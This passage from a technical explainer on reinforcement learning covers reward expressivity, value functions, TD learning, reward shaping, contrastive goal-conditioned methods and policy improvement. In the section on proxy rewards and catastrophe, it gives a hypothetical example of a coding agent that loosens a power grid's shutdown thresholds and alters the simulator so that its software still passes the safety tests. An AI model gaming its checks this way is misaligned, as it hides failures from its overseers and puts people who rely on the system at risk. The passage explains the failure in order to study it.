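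Now suppose the same person has already collected 100. The sure option gives √105 ≈ 10.25, while the gamble gives ½√111 + ½√100 ≈ 10.27, so the gamble is better. The right choice depends on past rewards, but a Markov reward cannot depend on them.

Skalse and Abate prove a general version for γ of at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable histories in the same order, their returns differ only in unit and zero point. Therefore, no Markov reward can turn every return into its square root, or into any of the standard risk-averse utilities. Exceptions exist in particular environments, such as those where every history ends in its own state, but a designer must know the environment in detail to use them.

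### Goals about what is possible

A founder may want to always be able to close the company and repay its debts, even if she never wants to do so. Skalse and Abate call such goals modal, because they concern what could happen as well as what does. They give the example of instructing an agent to always be able to return to where it started.

In a known environment, an ordinary reward can express this goal if the designer attaches a penalty to every state from which the agent cannot return. Those states differ between environments, and Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward expresses a genuinely modal goal in all environments. The designer would have to work out in advance which states to penalize in each new environment, although the agent is supposed to discover which states are irreversible.

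Modal goals can make an agent safer when its training environment differs from the real world. An agent that only avoids accidents in a simulator may learn to come very close to them. If its goal also includes avoiding states from which an accident could quickly follow, small errors in the simulator matter less.

### Constraints and the axioms

Designers often want to maximize one quantity while keeping another above a limit. Bowling and colleagues use an environment with two actions and four histories to show that such a goal can violate the independence axiom. A simpler example with the same structure is an investor who wants the highest expected profit while keeping an expected cash reserve of at least a required amount.

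| Plan | Profit ($ million) | Reserve relative to the required level ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2 | 0 |
| Gamble | 10 | −1 |
| Insured | 0 | +1 |

The investor prefers Steady to Gamble because only Steady meets the constraint. Each can be mixed equally with Insured by tossing a coin. The mixture of Steady and Insured has an expected profit of 1 and an expected reserve of +0.5. The mixture of Gamble and Insured has an expected profit of 5 and an expected reserve of 0, which is just enough to meet the constraint. The investor now prefers the mixture with Gamble, a reversal that violates independence.

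Continuity fails as well. The investor ranks Steady first, Insured second and Gamble last, so under continuity some mixture of Steady and Gamble would be exactly as good as Insured. But any chance of Gamble, however small, lowers the expected reserve below the limit and makes the mixture worse than Insured.

The other goals conflict with different parts of the theory:

| Goal | What it breaks | Reason |
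|---|---|---|
| Gamble in exactly one season | Temporal γ-Indifference | Gambling in winter is better after a steady summer and worse after a summer gamble. A step shared by two futures may shrink the difference between them but not reverse it. |
| Maximize the expected square root of the total | Temporal γ-Indifference | The worth of a further gain depends on earlier gains. |
| Maximize the lower of two expected returns | Independence | Two equally bad policies can become better when mixed. |
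| Give one objective absolute priority | Continuity | No gain in the second objective can make up for even a tiny expected loss in the first. |
| Always be able to repay the debts | The assumption that goals are preferences over histories | The same history can occur in two environments that differ in what else was possible. |

### Incomparable values

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) object instead to the completeness axiom. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observes that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. Likewise, there may be no common scale for comparing happiness with justice, or a walk on the beach with a breakfast.

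Suppose a founder cannot decide between selling the company and keeping it independent. If the two options were equally good, adding $1,000 to the sale price would make selling better. If the founder is still undecided after the increase, no pair of numbers can describe the preference, because two equal numbers would become unequal once the value of selling rose.

A designer can assign the numbers anyway so that the agent can make a decision, but the reward then contains a ranking that nobody held. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan don't want to abandon reward, but they advise designers to know what the axioms exclude and to consider other ways of describing goals.

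### Adding memory

Many of these goals become expressible if the state includes more of the past, as with the founder who dislikes gambling. In the season example, the state only needs to include the previous action. A reward of 1 for doing something different from last season, and 0 otherwise, then makes the two acceptable policies better than the other two.

A reward machine systematically records the agent's progress in a few internal states. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) gives the example of an agent in a simulated office that must complete subtasks in a fixed order, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. The agent's position does not show which subtasks are done, so the machine's internal state keeps track of them.

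For risk, the useful thing to remember is the return so far. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call this quantity the stock and update it at each step:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ + rₜ₊₁)/γ

With γ = 1, the stock is the starting amount plus all rewards so far. With γ below 1, dividing by γ keeps past rewards on the same scale as future ones. The person choosing between a sure 5 and an even chance of 11 could choose differently with a stock of 0 than with a stock of 100.

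An agent with this extra number can maximize the expected square root of its total, improve the average of its worst outcomes or keep its total near a target. For the square root, an ordinary reward is again enough if it equals the increase in the square root of the total at each step. Some other objectives require the agent to learn the whole distribution of returns instead of the average. The method also works only under certain conditions, such as the requirement that, with discounting, multiplying all totals by the same factor must not change which distribution the agent prefers.

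Ávila Pires and colleagues tested the idea on the video game Pong. They trained a single agent that could finish with different specific scores, and chose the score by setting the starting stock. Such an agent has more to learn than an ordinary one because it must learn how to act at every level of the stock.

Some attitudes to risk cannot be fully expressed by a reward, even when the agent has memory. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of what it received, its total is always 1. An agent that subtracts more than twice the variance from the mean prefers the second policy, which requires remembering the first reward. With that memory, a reward can make this policy the best. But the variance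 of a mixture is not the average of the variances of its parts, so a penalty on variance also violates independence, and no reward can rank all policies by this criterion, however much the agent remembers.

Defenders of the reward hypothesis can fairly count the season goal and the square root as successes, provided someone knows what to add to the state.

### Using several rewards

Another reply, from *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023), is to give the agent several rewards and set a minimum return for each. In the season example, suppose there are two rewards. Steady earns 0 on both, and Gamble earns +1 on the first and −1 on the second. With γ = 0.9, the return on the first reward is 0 without gambling, about 5 with gambling in one season and 10 with gambling in both. The return on the second is the negative of this. Minimum returns of 2 on the first and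 −8 on the second then admit exactly the two acceptable policies.

Miura proves that this works for every set of deterministic policies, provided that no acceptable policy leads to exactly the same visits as an unacceptable one. The construction may need one reward for each unacceptable policy, so up to 80 rewards in an environment with 81 policies. It separates acceptable policies from unacceptable ones but doesn't rank the policies within either group.

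Engineers can still train agents on goals of this kind. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for strict priorities, constraints, risk and some modal goals, though most of these algorithms handle only one type of objective. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective and finds none that is both highly expressive and easy to optimize. Reward machines, temporal logic and average reward can each express some task that the other two cannot.

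### Denying that the goal is rational

Bowling and colleagues reply that a constrained goal like the one in this example does not always fit their notion of goals and purposes. The investor's plan gives a good reason to agree. The investor chooses "heads Gamble, tails Insured" and tosses the coin. If it lands heads, only Gamble is left. Gamble alone violates the constraint, so the investor would now rather switch to Steady. Someone who expects to abandon a plan halfway through has probably not stated the goal correctly.

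The argument is weaker for an investor with a thousand companies. If half of them gamble and half are insured, the average reserve is an actual sum of money, and the investor has no reason to change the plan afterwards. Treating the whole portfolio as the outcome restores the axioms, but then the reward for one company depends on what happens to the others.

This reply also narrows the hypothesis. If every goal that breaks an axiom is irrational by definition, the hypothesis covers all rational goals but no longer "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". And wanting to gamble in only one season does not seem irrational.

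### A suitable reward that nobody can write down

Even when a suitable reward exists, a designer may be unable to specify it. For instance, it is hard to say how much reward a household robot should lose for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies this problem in a model that assumes the right reward exists.

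The designer's true reward r* gives every complete outcome a number between −1 and 1. The agent does not know r* and instead maximizes a proxy r̂, which the designer may have written in code or derived from people's choices between pairs of outcomes. The agent knows its environment and always finds the best policy for the proxy. Both rewards are consequentialist, meaning they depend only on the outcome and not on the actions that led to it.

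Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V†. This threshold is lower than the performance of a robot controlled by an untrained network, which falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. It is higher than the performance of a superintelligent robot that maximizes a randomly chosen reward, which might rearrange the world into something nobody wants.

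Their main theorem gives the least information about r* that the proxy must contain to keep expected performance at or above V†:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ ε)

I is the amount of information in bits. ε measures how well an agent does with an unrelated reward (its average performance plus half a standard deviation). D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how different a coin with probability V† of heads is from one with probability ε. It grows as ε approaches 0. p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The formula divides by p because any one good outcome may be unattainable, so the designer has to identify enough of them for the agent to find one it can reach.

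The size of the bound depends heavily on these inputs. With V† = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which a designer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues consider far more extreme values. For a coding agent that runs a company's software, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the agent might need millions or billions of alternatives.

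The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about similar ones. Human preferences don't fit this assumption, since someone who wants a company to succeed with 1,000 customers will be almost as happy with 1,001. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with equal rewards, and argue that the bound stays large if similar outcomes are attainable in the same circumstances. That condition is doubtful for large groups, since an agent that cannot produce one exact sales figure can often produce another close to it.

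Their example of a failure is easier to accept than the numbers. A coding agent manages the software of an energy grid, and its proxy reward favors few outages and good results in simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes the tests. The designer can forbid both tricks after discovering them, but would also have to foresee every other trick.

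Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, even a little information about r* is enough for some proxy to do better than the harmless but useless policy, provided the agent does not optimize the proxy too hard. Developers already limit optimization by keeping a new policy close to an earlier one or by stopping training early. The proof does not show how to find the right limit, and a strict limit also prevents the agent from achieving some of the outcomes the designer wanted.

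## How a value function predicts what will happen

A value function is a forecast of the rewards still to come under a given policy. Sutton (2000) classes it as a conditional prediction, like knowing how long it takes to drive to work. Anyone can check such a prediction by following the policy and comparing the result with the forecast.

### The Bellman equation

Each return contains the next one, since Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁. Averaging both sides over everything that can happen next turns this into an equation for values. By the Markov assumption, the average return from the next state s′ onwards is Vπ(s′), however the agent got there. So

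Vπ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′,ᵣ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γVπ(s′)]

This is the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. There is one such equation for each state, and the values are the unknowns. For a founder who always plays Steady, with γ = 1, they are:

V(Early) = 0.5 V(Traction) + 0.4 V(Early)

V(Traction) = 0.5 + 0.2 V(Early)

Failure adds nothing to either equation. The 0.5 in the second equation is the chance of Success times its reward of 1. The first equation gives V(Early) = ⅚ V(Traction). Substituting this into the second gives V(Traction) = 0.5 + ⅙ V(Traction), so V(Traction) = 0.6 and V(Early) = 0.5.

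For a founder who always gambles, the first equation becomes V(Early) = 0.6 V(Traction), and the solution is lower in both situations:

| Policy | V(Early) | V(Traction) |
|---|---|---|
| Always Steady | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Always Gamble | 0.34 | 0.57 |

Traction has a lower value for the gambler, even though the founder has no choice there, because one company in five falls back to Early, where the gambler gambles again.

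With many states, it is easier to solve the equations by repetition. Start with a value of 0 everywhere, put these values into the right-hand sides, and repeat with the results. For Early under Steady, this gives 0, 0.25, 0.35, 0.415 and so on towards 0.5. After n rounds, the number is the chance of succeeding within n steps. The method converges if γ is below 1 or if, as here, every episode ends. (Continuing tasks without discounting use average reward instead.)

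### Value as the chance of success

Without discounting, a company's return is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so the average return is the chance of success. Companies that always play Steady have an average return of 0.5, so half of them succeed.

If the possible outcomes differ in worth, the value is the chance of each outcome times its worth, added up. Suppose nine out of ten successful founders sell for $10 million and the tenth sells for $1 billion. From Early, a Steady founder has a 45% chance of the small sale and a 5% chance of the large one:

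0.45 × 10 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 54.5

The value is $54.5 million, and more than 90% of it comes from an outcome that 95% of founders never reach. The value no longer shows the chance of success, because a guaranteed sale for $54.5 million would have the same value.

The Bellman equation also works for predicting things other than reward. In *Thoughts on Reinforcement Learning for AI*, Precup presents general value functions, which replace the reward with any signal the agent wants to add up. If the signal is 1 on every step, the value is the expected number of steps until the company ends. From Early, this is 3 steps under Steady and about 1.8 under Gamble.

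A forecast of whether something will happen can be more useful than a forecast of when. Sutton gives the example of a bus that is certain to come between noon and one o'clock. Assigning a one-in-six chance to each ten-minute slot loses this certainty, because a passenger still waiting at 12:55 can be sure the bus will come within five minutes.

### Discounting as a risk of stopping

Suppose that after each step, the founder's investors close the company with probability 1 − γ, leaving it worth nothing. The discounted value is then the probability that the company succeeds before they close it. With γ = 0.9, the value of Early is about 0.40 under Steady and 0.30 under Gamble.

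Impatient investors change which action is better. With discounting, the equations for Early are:

- Steady: V(Early) = γ[0.5 V(Traction) + 0.4 V(Early)], so V(Early) = 0.5γ/(1 − 0.4γ) × V(Traction)
- Gamble: V(Early) = 0.6γ V(Traction)

Steady is better when 0.5/(1 − 0.4γ) is greater than 0.6, that is, when γ is greater than 5/12, or about 0.42. Below 5/12, Gamble is better. V(Traction) differs slightly between the two policies, but it rises with V(Early), so it cannot reverse the comparison. The benefit of Steady is the chance to try again, which a founder will seldom get if the chance that investors close the company after each step is more than 7/12.

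In Precup's general value functions, γ can depend on the state, so the risk that the investors stop a company could be high in Early and zero in Traction.

### Learning from outcomes or from later predictions

An agent that does not know the table of probabilities cannot write down the Bellman equation, but it can learn values from experience. The Monte Carlo method waits until the episode ends and then moves the estimate for each state it visited part of the way towards the return:

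V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Gₜ − V(Sₜ)]

The step size α might be 0.1. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does not wait. It replaces the return with the reward just received plus the discounted prediction for the next state:

V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)]

The part in square brackets is the TD error. If a Steady founder already has the correct values, with γ = 1, the errors are:

| Step | New prediction plus reward | Old prediction | TD error |
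|---|---|---|---|
| Early to Traction | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| Early to Early | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Early to Failure | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Traction to Success | 1 | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| Traction to Early | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Traction to Failure | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |

Correct values still produce errors on single steps, but the errors from each situation average to zero in the long run. From Early, for example, the average error, weighted by probability, is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.

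Using one estimate to improve another is called bootstrapping, and it makes the targets less noisy. For a Steady founder in Early, the Monte Carlo target is 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The TD target is 0.6, 0.5 or 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.17.

The drawback of TD is that its early targets are wrong. Suppose all estimates start at 0, α is 0.1, and the first company goes from Early to Traction to Success. Monte Carlo raises the estimates for Early and Traction to 0.1. TD raises only the estimate for Traction, because Early and Traction both had a value of 0, so the move between them produced no error. If a second company follows the same path, TD raises the estimate for Early by only 0.01. TD(λ) lies between the two methods. It passes part of each error back to earlier states, and λ sets how much.

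TD also makes more use of the Markov assumption than Monte Carlo does. Suppose only one company on record has changed its product halfway, and it reached Traction and then failed. Monte Carlo gives "changed product" a value of 0. TD, trained repeatedly on the same record, gives it a value of about 0.6, because it uses the value of Traction, which it estimates from many other companies. TD's estimate is better if a company's prospects at Traction don't depend on how it got there, but too optimistic if changing the product used up the cash.

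### The ten-year startup

When Patel asked how an AI could learn from a payout that comes once in ten years, Sutton pointed to TD learning. A chess player wants to win the game but can learn from capturing a piece, because the capture raises the player's forecast of winning, and that increase immediately reinforces the move. Similarly, a founder who makes progress becomes more confident of reaching the final goal, and this "rewards the steps along the way."

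In the founder example, reaching Traction raises the forecast from 0.5 to 0.6, and the founder can learn from the +0.1 immediately. If the company then fails, the error of −0.6 applies to the step out of Traction. Monte Carlo would update only after the failure, and would count that failure against the earlier step into Traction as well.

With γ = 1, the TD errors of a whole history add up to the final outcome minus the first forecast. A company that goes from Early to Traction to Success has errors of +0.1 and +0.4, which add up to 1 − 0.5.

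A single rise in the forecast does not prove that the action was good. A founder who usually plays Steady but gambles once and reaches Traction also sees a rise of 0.1. But a gamble fails four times in ten, so its average TD error is 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.14. This average is the advantage of Gamble, and an agent has to try the action many times to estimate it.

Sutton's answer also depends on a forecast that is already roughly right. If every estimate starts at 0, every TD error is 0 until the first company succeeds. A first-time founder has no earlier exits to learn from, so the first forecast has to come from elsewhere, such as the histories of other companies.

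### Intermediate rewards that do not change the goal

Designers often add intermediate rewards by hand, which is called reward shaping. As the bonus for reaching Traction showed, this can change the goal. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved which bonuses are safe. The designer chooses a number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and adds to the reward for each step

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

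This is safe because the discounted bonuses over a history of n steps add up to γⁿΦ(Sₙ) − Φ(S₀), since all the potentials in between cancel. If the end states have a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(S₀) for every policy, so the best policies remain the best. The result extends to tasks that never end if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because γⁿΦ(Sₙ) then approaches 0 as n grows.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. For any bonus that depends on the step but is not based on a potential in this way, there is some environment and some original reward for which the bonus makes a worse policy look best. A designer who knows the environment may still be able to use another kind of bonus safely.

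The safe version of the founder's bonus uses a potential of 0.2 for Traction and 0 elsewhere. With γ = 0.9, the founder gains 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 on reaching Traction and loses 0.2 on leaving it. The loss comes one step later, so discounting reduces it to 0.18, which cancels the gain.

If the potential is the value function, the shaped reward is Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ), which is the TD error. A rise in the forecast can therefore serve as an intermediate reward without changing which policy is best. This is true even if the forecast is wrong, provided that it stays fixed and the agent still maximizes the total reward, though a bad forecast may slow learning.

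A fixed bonus for captured pieces in chess has no such guarantee. Sutton told Patel that he admired how the program AlphaZero sacrifices material for a better position and waits a long time for the benefit. A player rewarded for captures would tend to avoid these sacrifices, but a good forecast of winning would rise when the player made one.

### Learning the chance of reaching a goal by classification

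Many tasks consist of reaching a particular state, and an agent can learn its chance of doing so by classifying states. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2020), in *C-Learning*, start from the idea of stopping at a random time. They ask how likely the agent is to be at the goal g when it stops:

(1 − γ) Σₖ γᵏ⁻¹ Pr(Sₜ₊ₖ = g | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

If a successful company stays in Success forever, this equals the discounted value from before, which is about 0.40 for Early under Steady with γ = 0.9. For a goal that the agent can leave, such as Traction, this quantity measures how much of the future the agent spends there, not the chance of ever getting there.

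Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that this probability is an ordinary action value when the reward is 1 − γ times the chance of being at the goal on the next step. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (2026), for example, still uses this identity.

C-learning estimates the probability by training a classifier on triples of a situation, an action and a second state. In half of the examples, the second state followed after a random number of steps, and in the other half it is a random state from the data. Suppose Success makes up a quarter of the random states and has a probability of 0.40 after playing Steady in Early. The best possible classifier assigns a probability of 0.40/(0.40 + 0.25) ≈ 0.62 that Success followed. The odds are 0.40/0.25 = 1.6, and multiplying them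 by 0.25 recovers the 0.40. The agent can skip this multiplication when it compares two actions for the same goal.

One reason not to use ordinary Q-learning is that a robot will almost never reach a goal's exact coordinates. If the reward is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, every action value is 0. Engineers usually avoid this with hindsight relabelling, which treats a state the robot reached as if it had been the goal. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine show that Q-learning with relabelling still does not learn the right probabilities.

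C-learning has a Monte Carlo version, which takes future states from recorded episodes, and a bootstrapped version, which needs only single steps. The bootstrapped version labels the next state as a future state. It also gives random states some weight as future states, in proportion to the classifier's odds for them one step later. This works because the odds satisfy a Bellman equation. The bootstrapped version also lets the agent learn about one policy from data collected by another.

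In a small continuous maze, using data from the policy under study, Q-learning with relabelling had more than three times the prediction error of either version. With data from a different policy, the bootstrapped version's error was 14% lower than Q-learning's. Q-learning's predicted probabilities consistently added up to less than 1, the correct total. Eysenbach and colleagues also predicted that Q-learning would work best when a fraction (1 + γ)/2 of the goals were random, or 95% for γ = 0.9, and their experiments confirmed this almost exactly.

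### Contrastive reinforcement learning and its successors

The 2022 method, contrastive reinforcement learning, is simpler. One neural network turns the situation s and action a into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the goal g. The score is the inner product of the two lists. Training raises the score for states that followed the action and lowers it for states from elsewhere in the data. With ideal training, the score equals the logarithm of p(g | s, a)/p(g), so the action with the highest score is the one most likely to lead to the goal. The main version uses no bootstrapping.

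Contrastive learning did well on simulated robot tasks. In the hardest task, moving an object from one bin to another, it was the only method to succeed when given the objects' positions. From camera images, its success rate stayed below 50%, but the other methods made no progress. With a fixed dataset, it beat every competitor on five of six maze tasks. On the hardest maze it scored 54, against 47.5 for the best TD method and 0 for another. This does not show that Monte Carlo is better than TD, because the two TD methods did not relabel goals. In the same paper, a combination of contrastive learning and bootstrapped C-learning was consistently among the best variants.

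*1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) then tested much deeper networks. Earlier work typically used about four layers. With up to 64 layers, simulated robots spent 2 to 50 times as long near their goals, and performance in one humanoid maze kept improving up to 1,024 layers. Performance often improved suddenly as layers were added. A humanoid controlled by a 4-layer network fell or threw itself towards the goal, with 16 layers it walked there, and with 256 it learned to vault over a wall.

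Maps of the learned values suggest why. In one maze, the robot has to move away from the goal to get around a wall. The 4-layer network gave high values to places close to the goal in a straight line, even behind the wall. The 64-layer network's values followed the route through the maze.

*PRTS* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) applies the idea to a general model for controlling robots. The model takes written instructions as goals and learns to estimate how close each action brings the robot to completing them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues trained it on 167 billion tokens of robot and reasoning data, and it reached state-of-the-art results on several simulated benchmarks and 14 real-world tasks. The method needs no labels for success or failure because it approximates the chance of completing a task as γ raised to the number of steps left in an expert's demonstration. This approximation assumes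 that the expert finishes, so it captures how long a task takes better than how likely the robot is to fail.

Contrastive learning can also overlook failure when failure ends the episode. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to how the method samples future states. It takes them only from before the failure and treats them as the whole future.

When the founder chooses Gamble, the company moves to Traction 60% of the time and to Failure 40% of the time. If we discard the failures, every remaining company is in Traction, and Gamble seems to work 100% of the time. The same mistake raises Steady's apparent success rate from 50% to about 56% (0.5/0.9), so Gamble's apparent lead grows from 10 percentage points to 44.

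Li and colleagues correct this by training a small extra network to predict the survival mass, the probability that the agent has not failed by a randomly chosen future time. Multiplying by this probability restores the right values: 1 × 0.6 for Gamble and 0.56 × 0.9 for Steady. They also give less weight to short episodes that ended in failure. With γ = 0.99, a robot that falls after 10 steps has a survival mass of about 0.10, but the old method gave its short future the same weight as any other.

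In tests of the correction on 12 simulated tasks, robots trained without it sometimes reached the goal and then fell or hit an obstacle. Robots trained with it survived longer and spent about as much time at the goal or more in every task, with large gains in nine.

Another difficulty arises when no recorded episode reaches the goal, so the agent has to combine pieces of several. On one such maze, *MSPR* (2026) reports a score of 53 for contrastive learning and 93 for a method that generates intermediate goals. Two simpler methods that bootstrap scored 44 and 34, so bootstrapping alone does not solve the problem.

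### Predicting values as categories

Classification also helps with ordinary values, where there is no goal state to recognize. Most deep reinforcement learning trains a network to output one number and penalizes the squared TD error. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) instead divides the range of possible values into bins and trains the network to give each bin a probability. The predicted value is the average of the bins' values, weighted by these probabilities.

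With bins at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the "two-hot" method represents a target of 0.6 by giving a weight of 0.6 to the bin at 0.5 and 0.4 to the bin at 0.75, so the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.6. A method called HL-Gauss spreads the weight over about six neighbouring bins in a bell shape. Both methods use the probabilities only to represent a single number. An older method, C51, predicts the actual distribution of returns. For a Steady founder in Early, C51 should learn to give half the weight to 0 and half to 1, whereas HL-Gauss puts most of the weight near 0.5.

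HL-Gauss gave the largest gains. Compared with the squared error, it improved performance by about 30% on single Atari games with one large architecture, 67% on robotic manipulation and 40% on the word game Wordle. A single network that learned many Atari games scored 1.8 to 2.1 times as high with HL-Gauss as with the squared error. Farebrother and colleagues attribute most of the gain to better handling of noisy targets and targets that change during training.

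Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, used TD learning with C51-style categories to train value networks of up to a billion parameters on benchmarks totaling 283 tasks. Enlarging a standard network without other changes made it perform worse, but their network improved with size because they also normalized the signals between layers and gave it a learned description of each task. They estimated that the larger, normalized network accounted for about 60% of the improvement. The categories helped by keeping tasks with large rewards from dominating training.

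This result shows that TD learning can use very large networks with the right design, which qualifies Wang and colleagues' finding that their TD methods stopped improving beyond four layers. According to *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers have since widely adopted categorical values for learning from data that other policies collected.

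### When value estimates go wrong

TD learning converges under standard conditions when it stores a separate value for each state. It can diverge when it combines bootstrapping, a network or formula that shares parameters between states, and data that does not match the policy being evaluated. Textbooks call this combination the deadly triad.

A well-known example has two states and one adjustable number, w. The estimate for state A is w, and the estimate for state B is 2w. A always leads to B, B ends the episode, and every reward is 0, so the correct w is 0. The TD error on the step from A to B is γ × 2w − w. With γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.08. Raising the estimate for A also raises the estimate for B, which raises the next target for A. If the data contains only this step, w grows to about 2,200 times its starting value after 100 updates.

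An agent that follows the whole episode also learns from the step out of B, where the TD error is −2w. That update multiplies w by 0.6, so w shrinks with each episode. Monte Carlo also avoids the growth in w, because its targets are actual returns. A common remedy in deep reinforcement learning is to compute the targets with an older copy of the network, called a target network. In this example the copy only slows the growth, because after each update of the copy, w moves towards 1.8 times the copied value.

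Rarely visited states cause a different kind of error. If ten companies reach Traction, the share that succeeds has a standard error of about 0.15 around the true 0.6, compared with about 0.015 for a thousand companies. Precup argues that an agent much smaller than its world will see only a tiny fraction of the possible histories and may never return to the same state. Such an agent must generalize from similar states. In the interview with Patel, Sutton said nothing in current training methods ensures that a network generalizes well. The network fits the cases it has seen, and people adjust the design until it works on other cases too.

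Larger networks do not make up for missing data. Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on the same experience, which a third network collected. The deep network did much better than the shallow one when the third network was deep and explored widely, but both did poorly when it was shallow. With a fixed dataset, extra depth brought little benefit. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cautious approach to fixed data, which uses the lowest chance of reaching the goal across a range of possible transitions. If the range includes the true transitions, the estimate will not be too optimistic.

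Even a perfect estimate becomes outdated when the policy changes. A founder who switches from Gamble to Steady raises the value of Early from 0.34 to 0.5, but the old estimate remains until new experience corrects it. If the records come from a founder who tossed a coin to make each choice, the Monte Carlo estimate for Early is about 0.40, which is wrong for both "always Steady" and "always Gamble".

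Contrastive learning has this problem because it combines episodes in which the agent was pursuing different goals. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that the method improves the policy, up to a small error, if it leaves out episodes whose actions would have been much more or less likely if the agent had been aiming for the state it reached. But leaving them out sometimes made the results worse, so the main experiments kept them in.

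## How predictions become choices

The simplest way to turn predictions into a choice is to take the action with the highest action value, which researchers call the greedy choice. This does not obviously work, because an action value describes the effect of departing from the current policy only once. A founder who always gambles might improve their chances by playing Steady once, but that alone does not show that playing Steady every time would be better still.

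### The policy improvement theorem

Let π be any policy, and let π′ be a policy that picks an action with the highest Qπ in every state. Then Vπ′(s) ≥ Vπ(s) for every state s, by the policy improvement theorem.

The proof looks ahead one step at a time. Vπ(s) is an average of action values, so it cannot exceed the highest of them:

Vπ(s) ≤ Qπ(s, π′(s)) = Eπ′[R₁ + γVπ(S₁) | S₀ = s]

The same inequality holds in the next state S₁, so we can replace Vπ(S₁) with something at least as large:

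Vπ(s) ≤ Eπ′[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²Vπ(S₂) | S₀ = s]

After n replacements, the right-hand side contains n rewards earned under π′, plus γⁿVπ(Sₙ). The last term goes to zero as n grows if γ is below 1 or every episode ends, leaving Vπ′(s). *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) proves the theorem in the same way, and *CertRL* (2020) contains a version for the proof checker Coq.

For the founder, with γ = 1, two rounds are enough:

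| Policy | V(Early) | V(Traction) | Q(Early, Steady) | Q(Early, Gamble) | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Gamble | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.34 | Steady |
| Always Steady | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.36 | Steady |

In the first row, Q(Early, Steady) = 0.5 × 0.568 + 0.4 × 0.341 ≈ 0.42. This is higher than 0.34, so the policy switches to Steady. In the second row, Steady is still the better action, so the policy doesn't change. The success probability rises with each step of the proof. A founder who plays Steady for the first n steps and gambles afterwards succeeds with probability 0.34, 0.42, 0.45, 0.47 and 0.48 for n = 0 to 4, rising towards 0.5.

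Policy iteration alternates between computing the values of the current policy and making the policy greedy with respect to those values. It stops when the policy is already greedy. No action is then better than the one the policy chooses, so the same proof with the inequality reversed shows that no other policy has a higher value in any state. Murphy notes that the method must stop, because each round before the last makes the policy strictly better and there are only finitely many deterministic policies.

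Value iteration saves work by choosing the best action after every update of the values, without waiting for them to settle. Starting from 0, its estimates for Early after the first three rounds are 0, 0.30 and 0.37. The 0.30 comes from Gamble, because the second estimate is the best chance of succeeding within two steps, which leaves no time for another try. From the third round on, Steady is better.

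### Q-learning

Both methods need the table of probabilities. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates the best action values from single steps of experience:

Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) ← Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γ maxₐ Q(Sₜ₊₁, a) − Q(Sₜ, Aₜ)]

This is a TD update with a maximum in the target. Suppose the founder's current estimates are 0.42 for Steady, 0.34 for Gamble and 0.57 for Traction, and the company falls back from Traction to Early. The target is 0.42, the estimate for the better action, even if the founder then gambles. With a step size α of 0.1, the estimate for Traction falls from 0.57 to 0.555.

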